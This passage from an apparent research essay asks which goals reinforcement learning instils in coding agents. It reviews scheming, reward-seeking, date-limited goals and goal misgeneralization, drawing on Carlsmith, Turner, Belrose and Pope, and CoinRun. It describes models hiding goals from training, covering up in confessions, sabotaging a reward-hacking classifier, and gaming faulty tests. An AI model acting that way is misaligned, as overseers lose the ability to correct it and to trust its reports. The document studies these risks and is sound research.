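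| | Stored reward | Reward until 2040, then paperclips | Reward on training tasks, paperclips elsewhere | Table of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches in 10,000 episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the goal favours on a new task in 2028 | reward | reward | paperclips | no entry |
| What the goal favours on a new task in 2041 | reward | paperclips | paperclips | no entry |

During training, an agent with a date-limited goal would act just as a reward-seeker would and earn the same rewards, so behavioural fitness doesn't distinguish the two either.

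If such a goal can switch on any of the 36,500 days in the century after training, and to any of 10,000 new aims, there are 365 million possible goals. One of them, "stored reward until the switch, working software after it", would suit the developers very well. A perfect training record is therefore no evidence of whether the untested part of a goal is harmful.

A more realistic version of the goal limited to training tasks is to seek reward only when a task looks graded. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that the models people use every day don't behave like unconditional reward-seekers, which would waste huge amounts of time on strategies that are rewarded only in training. Another replies that this doesn't match their own experience or other people's. The training record can't settle the disagreement, because every task in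 it was graded.

### Long-term goals served by a good score

Schemers seek reward in training as a way of gaining power later. One might want paperclips over all time and try to score well in training because a good score helps it reach deployment with that goal intact. Its behaviour would change when its opportunities changed, so it needs no built-in switch.

To show how such a goal might arise, Carlsmith describes a model that developers train to collect gold coins. As long as the model doesn't know that other episodes exist, "get coins on this episode" and "get coins over all time" earn the same reward. The unlimited goal may even be the more natural one to learn, since a time limit is an extra condition. For example, a model that has five minutes to work on a maths problem may still want to solve it after the time runs out.

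A goal with no time limit can also reduce a model's reward. If the model has five minutes to work on a problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within a century, it scores badly. Developers can exploit this by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalising it for accepting. But this method works reliably only before the model understands its training. Afterwards, a schemer might turn down the trade for strategic reasons.

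Training could also turn an existing non-schemer into a schemer because scheming earns more reward. Gradient updates can do this only if a series of small changes leads to scheming and each change raises the reward. Carlsmith doubts that any tiny adjustment to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a path in networks, because they have so many weights.

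In 2023 Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a model trained with standard methods would scheme, if it was goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human level. One reason for doubt is that scheming might not work, because training might keep changing the model's goal even while the model scores well.

### Mixtures of narrow goals

An agent can also earn full reward by having several goals that each cover part of the training tasks. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls these mixtures *kludges*, and suggests that one might include hardcoding test cases and flattering the user. One example is the agent described earlier, which wants working software but has two narrow habits for gaming tests. It earns all 205 rewards that it would miss if it wanted only working software.

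Mixtures fall between a single goal and the table of answers, and their descriptions get longer as training becomes more varied. Suppose each kind of grading error requires a separate habit, which adds 100 bits to the description of "working software", while replacing that goal and its habits with "whatever the grader passes" would add 400 bits in total. The mixture is then 200 bits shorter than the grader goal with two kinds of error, but 4,600 bits longer with 50. If training favors short descriptions, more varied errors should make the mixture less likely and the grader goal more likely.

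### Reward on other episodes

A reward-seeker might also care about rewards beyond its own episode, such as those of every copy of the model that shares its weights. Let R be the reward on the current episode and S the total on all the others. This agent's goal is a high R + S. If its actions can't affect S, whatever maximises R also maximises R + S, so training on isolated episodes can't distinguish the two goals.

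An analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026 compares them. It argues that models may start with the broader goal, because the text they learn from tends to refer to an AI as a single individual with the model's name, and because developers train models to have a consistent character. It also cites a model that researchers had built to exploit its graders. When asked to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking, the model subtly weakened the instructions, although the classifier would not be judging that episode. The analysis treats this as weak evidence, since the researchers had built the model to hack.

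The two goals lead to different behavior when actions in one episode affect reward in others. In a technique called *confessions*, a model does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for an honest account of what it did. Suppose honesty earns 1 and a cover-up earns 0, but honesty would lead the developers to close a loophole worth 0.1 on each of 50 later episodes. An agent that cares about all the episodes would cover up, giving up 1 to keep 5, and training would discourage the cover-up. Shared coding projects could create a similar conflict if each copy of the model earns reward for its own part and loses some by helping the others.

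This pressure might narrow the agent's goal to the current episode, or it might teach the agent to act as if its goal were narrow so that training doesn't change its real goal. According to the analysis, narrowing is fairly easy because both goals aim at reward and only the agent's idea of itself has to change. The broader goal is also harder to keep because the agent is repeatedly tempted to act on it by chances to help other copies, whereas an agent that wants paperclips knows it can't get them in training and loses nothing by waiting. On the other hand, an agent that hides a broader goal is more likely to pass the developers' tests, and a reward-seeker already has to understand how people supervise it.

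If a near-future model is one of these three types, the analysis tentatively gives a 55% chance that it seeks reward on the episode, a 25% chance that it seeks reward beyond the episode and protects that goal from training, and a 20% chance that it seeks reward beyond the episode but doesn't protect that goal.

The choice of algorithm can also matter. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent each day either took 1 point for itself or gave 10 points to the next day's agent. A simple policy-gradient method learned to take the point. Under some settings, Q-learning, which tracks the average reward for each action, learned to give about 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives also tends to start the day with 10 points from the day before, and Q-learning can credit those points to the current day's giving. Calling a day an "episode" therefore doesn't guarantee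 that training ignores what happens the next day.

### Ways to rule out the contrived goals

"Reward until 2040, then paperclips" takes more bits to specify than plain reward. If a model already has the concepts, picking one of 36,500 days takes about 15 bits and picking one of 10,000 later goals takes about 13. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, each goal of this kind is about 365 million times less likely than plain reward. But there are 365 million of them, so together they would be as likely as plain reward if specifying the switch itself took no bits. If the switch took another 10 bits, the whole family would be about a thousandth as likely as plain reward. The table of answers is far less likely still, because at 100 characters per answer it needs 8 million bits.

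These lengths depend on the language. Goodman made the point with a second invented word, *bleen*, which applies to things examined before 2040 if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2040, otherwise bleen", and would think green was the colour with an arbitrary date in its definition. Likewise, a language could have one short word for "reward until 2040, then paperclips" and another for "paperclips until 2040, then reward", and its speakers would then need a date to define plain "reward".

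Computer scientists have a partial answer. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in programming language A, and K_B(x) the same for language B. If both are general-purpose languages, then:

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The constant c is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two, and it is the same for every x. Carlsmith is unsure when it is safe to ignore such constants. They could easily matter here, because the largest gap between the original targets was 1,969 bits, or about 246 characters, and few translators are that short.

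Carlsmith prefers to measure complexity in a network by counting the weights it uses to represent something. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million weights on average. A schemer with the simplest imaginable goal would then save about a millionth of the network. Even that is an overestimate, because every capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway, so the schemer can save only on the weights needed to turn an existing concept into a goal. The Japanese idea of wabi-sabi, the beauty of imperfect and impermanent things, may take more weights to represent than pleasure does, but it isn't obvious that it takes more to make it a goal once a model has both concepts.

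Nobody knows how a network would encode goals, which makes it hard to tell which goals would be simple for it. A condition such as "when the task looks graded" might add almost no complexity if the network already represents that information, and a lot if it doesn't. The network may also not store goals separately from the rest of its computation. Experiments can still measure some of the biases in what training produces.

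Goodman's answer to grue was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so they are entitled to keep using "green". The nearest equivalent for a model would be the concepts that were already useful in its earlier training. Entrenchment counts against date-limited goals, but it doesn't clearly favour the stored reward, because the text that language models learn from contains far more about people trying to make things work than about anyone trying to raise a number in a training system's memory.

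Disuse might also remove a contrived goal. Whatever part of the network would pursue paperclips in 2040 has no effect during training, and some training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, so that only useful weights keep their size. If the shrinkage is 0.001% per step, an unused weight keeps 37% of its size after 100,000 steps and about 0.005% after a million. Shrinkage is less likely to remove the goal if it relies mostly on weights that the model also uses for other things. Carlsmith reports a related objection from the researcher Katja Grace that once a schemer is playing along with training, its exact goal no longer affects its behaviour, so the goal could drift. But the model could remain a schemer even if its goal drifted, for example from paperclips to staples.

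Speed counts mainly against schemers, because they have to work out that reward serves their goal and keep checking for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of their simpler goals, and suggests that developers could increase it by putting models under time pressure. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that slowness can presumably hurt a motivation only by lowering reward, so its effect is part of fitness. If the extra reasoning makes a schemer run out of time on 20 of the 10,000 tasks, the schemer misses 20 rewards, about a tenth as many as an agent that wants only working software.

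None of these considerations deals with every rival:

| Goal | Rewards missed in the imaginary run | Length in English, compared with "stored reward" | Parts that training never uses | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward until 2040, then paperclips | 0 | slightly longer | yes | almost none |
| Table of answers | 0 | millions of bits longer | no | none |
| Paperclips over all time | 0, if it reasons fast enough | about the same | no, though training doesn't depend on what it wants | yes |
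| Working software plus two habits | 0 | longer | no | little |
| Reward for every copy | 0, if episodes are isolated | slightly longer | concern for other copies, if episodes are isolated | little |
| Working software | 205 | about the same | no | none |

### Counting the schemers

The *strict counting argument* is that training will probably produce a schemer, unless something favours the other kinds of model, because more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers. In the gold-coin example, a model that does as its developers intend has to want coins on the episode, and a reward-seeker has to want reward. A schemer can want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, as long as it wants it over a long enough period. The same reasoning counts against the stored reward, which is only one of the many goals that fit.

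Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version, because it assumes training is equally likely to choose any individual model. A city might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is a poor guide to where Bob will eat if he prefers Mexican food. Selection can also overcome very lopsided numbers. If schemers' goals outnumber the rest by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, and each training step can halve the remaining candidates, 100 steps are enough to cancel the advantage. Carlsmith is moved instead by a *hazy* version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone gives a good reason why training would avoid it.

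In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add, though real networks do. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function chosen at random from all those that get the 992 problems right would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering any new problem correctly. Nearly all of these functions are like grue, in that they match addition on the training problems and give arbitrary answers elsewhere.

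Networks can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks often had weights close to those of networks that worked well. Ordinary training did not produce the bad ones, however many there were.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a random line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if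 you draw it at a right angle to a radius through a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random. Choosing a line or a goal "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made.

Several replies accept the facts about addition but dispute the lesson. Some commenters say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things, because simple functions correspond to many more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones do, so a count of settings predicts that networks will learn to add. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, since a short specification leaves more details free to vary, and each way of filling them in adds one to the count. The 365 million date-limited goals are an example, because their number exactly offsets the longer specification each one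 needs. Byrnes accepts that such counts mean little for models that can't yet scheme. In another exchange under the essay, one of its authors questions whether we can learn anything about neural networks by reasoning about the length of programs on idealised computers.

Carlsmith replies that the addition example shows that training disfavours networks that overfit, but doesn't explain why it would also disfavour schemers. A network that overfits handles new problems differently from old ones, whereas a schemer pursues the same long-term goal on both. Belrose and Pope say training would disfavour schemers because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, and a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically on subtle signs that it can escape. If they are right, the same tendency would count against a goal that switches at midnight.

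Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, far below Carlsmith's 25%, though Carlsmith's figure applies only to models that are already capable and goal-directed. The 2026 post takes a position in between, that counting possible goals gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works. That seems right. Many rival goals fit every episode, so a perfect fit doesn't single out the stored reward, but the number of rivals can't show which of them training would produce.

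### One prior for every goal

Anyone defending the argument for the stored reward needs a reason to dismiss rival goals. "Reward until 2040, then paperclips" fits training as well as the stored reward does, so fit alone gives no basis for predicting what a model will do after training. But if training favors some goals for reasons other than fit, those reasons also apply to the goal of working software. Carlsmith notes that such biases can lead a learning process to produce a model that fits the data worse, much as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory to one that fits slightly better.

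The defender can reply that a weak prior could rule out the contrived goals without being strong enough to favor the intended one. The goal that switches in 2040 only ties with the stored reward, so the slightest preference against switches would exclude it. The intended goal, working software, starts 1,969 bits behind the stored reward, or 969 with the audits described earlier, so it would need a much stronger prior.

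This is a good answer to the date-limited goals, but not to the schemer or the agent that wants reward for all its copies. Both of their goals can fit the training episodes as well as the stored reward does, and neither is obviously contrived, so even a slight bias in what networks learn could favor either these goals or the stored reward. Nobody can tell which without knowing the biases of real networks.

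The 1,969 bits may also be an overestimate of what a prior would have to overcome. They measure prediction errors, whereas an agent that wanted working software would lose only 205 rewards, in about 2% of the run. A strong enough disposition towards honest repairs, learned from text, could persist through all 305 mismatches.

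## Whether a policy can acquire reward as its goal at all

Comparing the stored reward with its rivals assumes that a policy could acquire it as a goal. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is unlikely. Reward changes a policy, but the policy may never observe the reward or act to obtain it.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly thinking about reward. The essay mainly argues that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. It also argues that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is. For example, when developers give a robot a point for putting rubbish in a bin, the point strengthens whatever circuits recognised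 the rubbish and moved the arm, but it doesn't represent the value of a clean floor.

### Turner's case, step by step

Reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot bins some rubbish. The computations in the robot's network before the press were probably about rubbish, so the press strengthens a disposition to grab rubbish. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. With that wording, it is less obvious why the robot would seize the button, since training has never reinforced a decision it made in order to get its cognition updated.

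Second, the policy usually doesn't observe the reward. The reward goes to the training algorithm, and it doesn't exist yet when the policy chooses an action. The policy can see the rubbish, however. For this reason, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, expects reward to be a hard goal to learn.

Third, reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. If the robot thought "grabbing this will be rewarded", reinforcement could strengthen that thought, and Turner accepts that the robot could come to want reward this way. But it's unclear why the robot would have that thought in the first place, since a robot trained in a blue room could equally have acted on the thought that putting rubbish in the bin leads to blue walls.

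Fourth, the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't apply to realistic agents. *Value iteration*, for example, keeps a table of how much future reward each state offers, and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step at its desk, and a faulty terminal would give it a single reward of 1,000 after 20 steps. With γ at 0.9, staying at the desk forever is worth 10, and the distant reward alone is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122. After enough updates, the values in the table lead the agent to the terminal. Policy-gradient updates give no such push to an agent that has never been there. Turner, whose example is cocaine on the other side of the world, also notes that an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

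Developers select for high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will get agents that seek it. By the same reasoning, animals should aim to pass on their genes, because evolution selected for that, but they don't. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly.

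That last reply works only to the extent that the targets coincide. In the imaginary run, the stored reward and the grader's verdict almost always coincided, but an agent that pursued only working software would have received 205 fewer rewards.

Finally, an agent that already has a goal has a reason to protect it. A robot that cares about binning rubbish, and understands that pressing the button would make it care about pressing the button instead, will not press it. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can foresee this effect. He allows that reward may become a secondary value but doubts it will be the main one.

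### Two changes to the argument

The third step was stronger in the essay's first version, which held that an agent that doesn't think about reward before getting it won't become a reward optimizer, because it would have no such thoughts to reinforce. Turner withdrew this claim in November 2022. The revised essay says that training could connect a prediction of reward to an action and so create a new motive, though this is only one of the things training might do.

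A small extension of the earlier toy rule shows how. Suppose the log-odds that a coding agent special-cases a test are:

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ be 1 when the tests check only one input, and x₂ be 1 when the network predicts that special-casing would be rewarded. At first b is −1.39 and both weights are 0, so the chance of special-casing is 0.2 and the prediction has no influence. In one episode both inputs are 1, the agent happens to special-case, and the reward is 1. With a step size of 0.5 and b held fixed, each weight rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.4. On a later task where only x₂ is 1, the chance of special-casing is 0.27.

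The prediction of reward now influences the agent, although it played no part in the action that earned the reward. If the network hadn't made the prediction, x₂ would have been 0 and w₂ wouldn't have changed. So the network has to represent reward, at least roughly, but it doesn't already have to be motivated by it.

An input for blue walls would have gained 0.4 too, so Turner is right that one episode can't favour reward over blue walls, but many episodes can. The walls are just as blue on tasks where special-casing fails, and if failures have a negative advantage, they push the weight on the blue-wall input back down. They lower the weight on an accurate prediction of reward less, because that prediction is mostly active when the action is rewarded. Turner accepts that training on a broad range of tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, might reinforce computations about reward on all of them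 and each task-specific computation only on its own task. The same training would also favour an agent that simply liked doing each of the rewarded activities.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without having it predict what its actions will lead to. These methods include PPO and REINFORCE, the simple rule used throughout the imaginary run. Developers train language models with methods of this family, so most of the dispute about coding agents remains.

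### Agents that plan, and agents that learn to

A *model-based* agent predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the action with the best one. If it scores those results with a learned model of reward, it optimises that model's output by construction. AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that no real computer could run, maximises reward in this way. Turner accepts this but doubts that any real trained system approaches AIXI as it improves. Cohen's idealised agent is much closer to AIXI than to a policy-gradient network.

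Practical systems can also have this property. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The whole system optimises the score, whatever the language model inside it does. AlphaZero, a board-game program, chooses each move in its search to maximise an estimate of the chance of winning, plus a bonus for exploring. This doesn't mean that either system optimises the number in a training computer's memory. AlphaZero's search models the board but not the computer, so it can't include actions that change the record of who won. Turner doesn't expect even this kind of search to produce a reward optimizer, and suggests that what matters is how much of the system's computation goes into searching while it runs.

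Turner's essay imagines an agent that likes raspberries and avoids a highly rewarded blueberry because it foresees that the blueberry would change its tastes. Jacob Cannell objected in the comments that an agent able to predict its own updates must also be able to predict its reward, and that any sensible model-based agent would then take the blueberry. He is right if the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward, but an agent that ranks them by raspberries can predict the reward perfectly and still refuse the blueberry.

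Model-free training can also produce a policy that tracks reward without further training. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the left one usually gives a reward. A network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the levers are swapped after training. A network with a memory, trained by the same algorithm but shown its past rewards, can learn a policy that switches levers after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure multiplies the odds that the levers have been swapped by four. If the initial chance of a swap is 1 in 1,000, five failures in a row make a swap slightly more likely than not.

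The outer algorithm is model-free in both cases, but the second network has learned to work out where reward is and go there. This weakens the claim that model-free training never produces reward-directed behaviour. The network could learn this only because it saw its rewards, whereas a coding agent doesn't see the stored reward during an episode. The agent does see the results of the tests it runs, so it could learn to try one thing after another until they pass. That makes the grader's verdict an easier goal to acquire than the stored reward.

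### Selection for X

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave the main selection-based reply in a comment on the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time.

In an exchange with Ngo, Christiano put the point more generally. A policy selected for achieving X will tend to achieve X in new situations, regardless of what the policy thinks about, and this holds for many X that coincide in training. If a policy has found creative ways to get reward across a very broad range of tasks, "it will get a lot of reward on the next one" is among the safest predictions about it.

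The rule makes contradictory predictions, though, where the various X conflict, as "reward" and "reward until 2040" do. Christiano answered in part that most natural ways of extending "reward" to new situations lead to the same dangerous behaviour. If a policy behaves badly in some other way, people will probably notice and train on those cases too. He also conceded that pursuing reward may do little better than a "soup of heuristics", so nobody can confidently predict which one training will find. He thought there was about an even chance that training would find the reward-directed policy in time to matter.

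Ngo's second objection was that "reward" has no clear meaning outside training. A deployed model that wanted reward would first have to persuade people to add its current episode to the training data. Christiano replied that training would discourage this, because it selects for high reward on the episodes it uses. Ngo then asked whether an agent would misbehave to get its episode included if it were credibly told that this was the only way. On Christiano's account, the episodes used for training would then show misbehaviour and low reward, so the updates would discourage misbehaving. The agent should end up acting as if its episode will be used for training, without trying to get it used.

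Turner asked what the reward would be for an AI that copies itself to another server just before the original laboratory blows up. Christiano agreed that such cases are ambiguous, but thought that for ordinary work the reward is clearly what the episode would get if developers sampled it for training.

The participants disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Cotra thought it about 50% likely that a model would care about some version of reward. Ngo found it plausible that a model would want reward on the current episode for its own sake, or seek reward to protect some other long-term goal, but he doubted that a model would want reward as an end over the long term.

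In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra tries to shift the burden of proof to those who expect a powerful model not to play the training game. She argues that they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. Before relying on such a claim, she would want to see researchers correctly predict such shortfalls many times. This is a fair demand on anyone who feels safe, but it is weaker as evidence that a reward goal will form, since training can fall short of the best possible reward in ways that nobody predicted.

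### A model that has already read about reward

Turner's robot had to discover reward, whereas a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward hacking before its first rewarded episode. In the toy example, x₂ could therefore be active from the start. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he hadn't analysed this case.

Because of this, Turner has since given up one argument, which was that a main goal has to form early in training, when a system knows nothing about reward. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, for three reasons. Models already have the concept of reward, so training can reinforce thoughts that use it. They may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act it out. And it seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, even just by telling it to. *A Toy Environment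 For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a change in this direction, with a model that came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during training.

An agent that knows about reward must still try acting on that knowledge before training can reinforce doing so. Wei Dai, another commenter on Turner's essay, imagined an agent that sees its reward as an input and considers whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent answers "bad idea", Dai argued, a slight change towards "good idea" would raise its expected reward, so training should make that change. Quintin Pope replied that there is no gradient towards an answer the agent never gives, but Matthew Gray thought there plainly was one.

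Both can be right, because they describe different gradients. Suppose the agent answers "good idea" once in a million episodes. The gradient averaged over everything the agent might do then points slightly towards that answer. But the algorithm estimates the gradient from what the agent did, and in 10,000 episodes there is only about a 1% chance that the answer comes up at all. Oliver Sourbut qualified this by noting that an update for one action can also affect similar ones, and that much of reinforcement learning's design is meant to make agents explore.

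### What the model learns to want first

Early tasks are usually easy, so reward coincides with doing them properly. Byrnes argued in the comments on the essay that an agent might come out of this stage wanting task completion, reward, or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Another participant in the exchange with Ngo thought visible things, such as a finish line or a gold coin, were more likely to become goals. They are in front of the agent when it decides, so training can attach a motive to them before the agent can predict reward well.

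Suppose a coding agent comes to want working software before it encounters faulty tests. Christiano doubted that this early goal would last unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden distinguished two kinds of mismatch. If reward and the task diverge only in rare, extreme situations, such as taking control of the reward system, the agent might never enter those situations. If they differ slightly almost all the time, as when a model could nearly always score a little higher by considering what its rater likes, the pressure on the early goal is hard to escape. Byrnes replied that other features of training, such as a penalty on complexity, might still favour the policy that earns slightly less reward.

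The agent may also defend its first goal. Byrnes suggested that a smart agent could avoid situations where reward would change what it wants, as some people refuse to try addictive drugs. In a commenter's story, which Turner endorsed, an agent is rewarded for human approval. It first learns to be honest and kind, then notices that tricking people would be reinforced, and avoids doing so to keep itself from becoming an agent that wants to trick them. Daniel Filan doubted the story because complicated tasks also reward trying new things in case they turn out well. Turner expected the agent to become more selective and explore only where its values weren't at risk.

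A coding agent has less control over what it encounters than a person avoiding drugs, because its developers choose its tasks. It can't avoid faulty tests, but it can refuse to satisfy them. Under the simplest training rule, refusals don't change the agent, so one that never lapses keeps its goal. GRPO strongly reinforces a single lapse in a group of four attempts and discourages the three refusals. If each attempt has a 1% chance of lapsing, about 4% of groups will contain a lapse. The agent therefore has to refuse in every attempt, without being able to see its other attempts in the group.

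The agent could also protect its goal as a schemer would, by satisfying the faulty test now so that it can write working software later. Whether this succeeds depends on what the update strengthens. If it strengthens the whole chain of reasoning, the original goal survives and reward becomes a means to it. If it mostly strengthens the habit of doing whatever passes the test, the original goal may gradually stop affecting the agent's behavior.

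So whether later mismatches dislodge an early goal depends on how often they occur, whether the agent ever tries the alternative, and whether reinforcement strengthens the agent's reasons for acting along with the act.

### Reward hacking and the two meanings of "reward"

Language models now hack their rewards often enough that people ask Turner whether the 2022 essay was wrong. In a later essay, Turner answers that "reward hacking" covers two things. *Specification gaming* is producing high-scoring work in an unintended way, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. *Reward optimization* is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function or searching for the input that a particular reward model scores highest. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, and that the 2022 essay was about reward optimization.

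A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should hardcode this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AIs talk in the text it learned from. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or value it as an end. The 2022 essay argued against only the last of these possibilities. Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that training had nudged towards tampering altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That fits Turner's view, but a model that seldom thought of tampering could produce the same figure whatever it wanted.

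It can be hard to tell whether an agent wants reward as a means or as an end. In principle, an agent that wants it as a means should lose interest once reward no longer serves its further goal, while an agent that wants it as an end should not. Ngo argued that if everyone agrees agents are likely to value reward strongly as a means, that is some reason to think they could come to value it as an end, unless the two kinds of value form in very different ways.

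The distinction matters less for the argument about the stored reward than it does for Turner. Both kinds of reward-seeker special-case the tests during training, and so does a specification gamer whose only goal is for the tests to pass. Even if Turner's essay is entirely right about reward as an end, developers could still get a model that games every faulty test.

### Disagreements about words, and about models

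Some of the argument is over whether to call reward an "objective", which makes no difference to how a trained model behaves. An earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had called reward the *base objective*, meaning what training selects for, and distinguished it from whatever the trained model pursues. Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote that paper, replied to Turner that they had always understood that reward acts only by reinforcing. Van Merwijk considered the choice of word a question of terminology. Turner thought the word kept leading people into mistakes, including researchers who gave the right answer when pressed. Ngo suggested speaking separately of the algorithm's target and the policy's target.

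The term "reward optimizer" causes a more serious difficulty, because the later essay in effect adds a requirement to the 2022 definition, that the agent must pursue the signal itself. Suppose an agent reliably writes that April has 31 days when a faulty test requires it, and would rather do that than write 30 and fail. It chooses reward over completing the task, so it looks like a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition, but under the later essay's distinction it is gaming a specification. People who held Turner to the original definition therefore had some grounds for thinking that reward hacking counted against his claim.

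According to the later essay, its prediction would be proved wrong if someone published a system that, across varied tasks, chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it can't have both. The tendency would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught the system to maximise reward, and the system would have to try to influence the signal itself. Refuting a second, stricter prediction would also require evidence that reinforcement learning alone was responsible, for instance from a model that had never read about AI. This matters to the argument from fit because if a model seeks reward because it has read that AIs do, the perfect match between stored reward and reinforcement may have had little to do with it.

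Defenders of the argument therefore need more than examples of cheating. They need an example of a model that stops trying to pass the tests once it learns that something else determines its reward, and evidence that this came from training rather than from what the model had read. Turner's side has to show that an early goal, such as producing working software, survives long training on varied tasks with faulty graders, in models that can already predict what those graders will accept. How reinforcement works isn't enough to show this, because the same update that strengthens the goal of producing working software can also make the model more likely to act on its predictions of reward.

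## Which of several fitting goals training selects

An agent is most likely to keep an early goal when switching to another would never have earned more reward. The clearest case is a tie, in which two goals would have earned the same reward on every training episode. Researchers can design training to produce a tie, then test the agent where the two goals lead to different actions and see which one it follows. They can also make one goal earn slightly more reward during training and see whether the agent learns that goal.

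### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in simple video games and then tested them in changed versions. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The layout varied between levels, so the agent had to learn to play and couldn't just memorise a route. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

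In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" both fitted every training episode, and the agent learned to go right. The stored reward also fitted every episode, but the agent was never likely to pursue that, because it saw only the pixels on the screen and knew nothing about computers. The result is therefore evidence about how training selects between two goals that both involve things the agent can see.

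An agent might also run right out of habit, without any goal. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ through a level. The first considers many possible goals R, gives each a prior weight η(R), and asks how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the path:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the goals R

The second quantity comes from the same calculation for "devices", which follow fixed rules and have no goals. If an agent earns little reward in the new levels, but goals still explain its paths better than devices do, it has kept its skills and is pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers calculated both quantities in a small grid world. Their further tests in CoinRun favoured "go right" over the rival explanation "go to the wall".

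When the coin was in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test levels, and a higher percentage made them more likely still. In the imaginary coding run, an agent that wants only working software also loses reward on about 2% of episodes. But a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so training has plenty of chances to reinforce getting it, whereas a coding agent with a firm habit of honest repair might almost never try to satisfy a faulty test.

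In a maze game, mismatches had less effect. The agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. Going to the cheese now fit the training episodes better, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

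The same training can teach two parts of one agent different things. The CoinRun agent had both a policy and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic learned to value a location, while the policy learned to move in a direction. Even training a network directly to predict reward, as the critic was, doesn't guarantee that it will track what the reward depends on.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, not only as a means to reward.

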